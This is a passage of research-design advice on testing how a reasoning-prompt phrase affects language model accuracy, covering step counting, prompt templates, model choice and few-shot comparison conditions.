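- Count how often the model writes steps in every condition, including hidden reasoning tokens, and read a sample of the visible answers, since length alone can mislead.
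- Use many templates and several wordings of any request for a direct answer.
- Accept correct answers in any format, and leave enough tokens for the model to finish.
- Choose problems on which the model is neither nearly perfect nor nearly always wrong.

The choice of model matters as much as the experimental design. If a flagship model always reasons before replying, researchers can't tell whether the phrase would have started that reasoning. A pretrained model without instruction tuning is a better subject. Its training data should preferably be public, so that researchers can test the task-location account by checking how often such phrases come before worked solutions.

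To compare the two theories, researchers would also need to test the phrase with no examples, with examples that give only answers, and with examples that include worked solutions. In a forced condition, the model can't write steps, so the examples can't affect its accuracy by changing how often it writes them. If correct examples of an unfamiliar rule still improve the answers there, and examples with shuffled answers do not, the model is using the pairing of questions with answers. The phrase should add little in that condition if it works by starting a written solution. If it helped as much as usual, it would have to work within a single forward pass.
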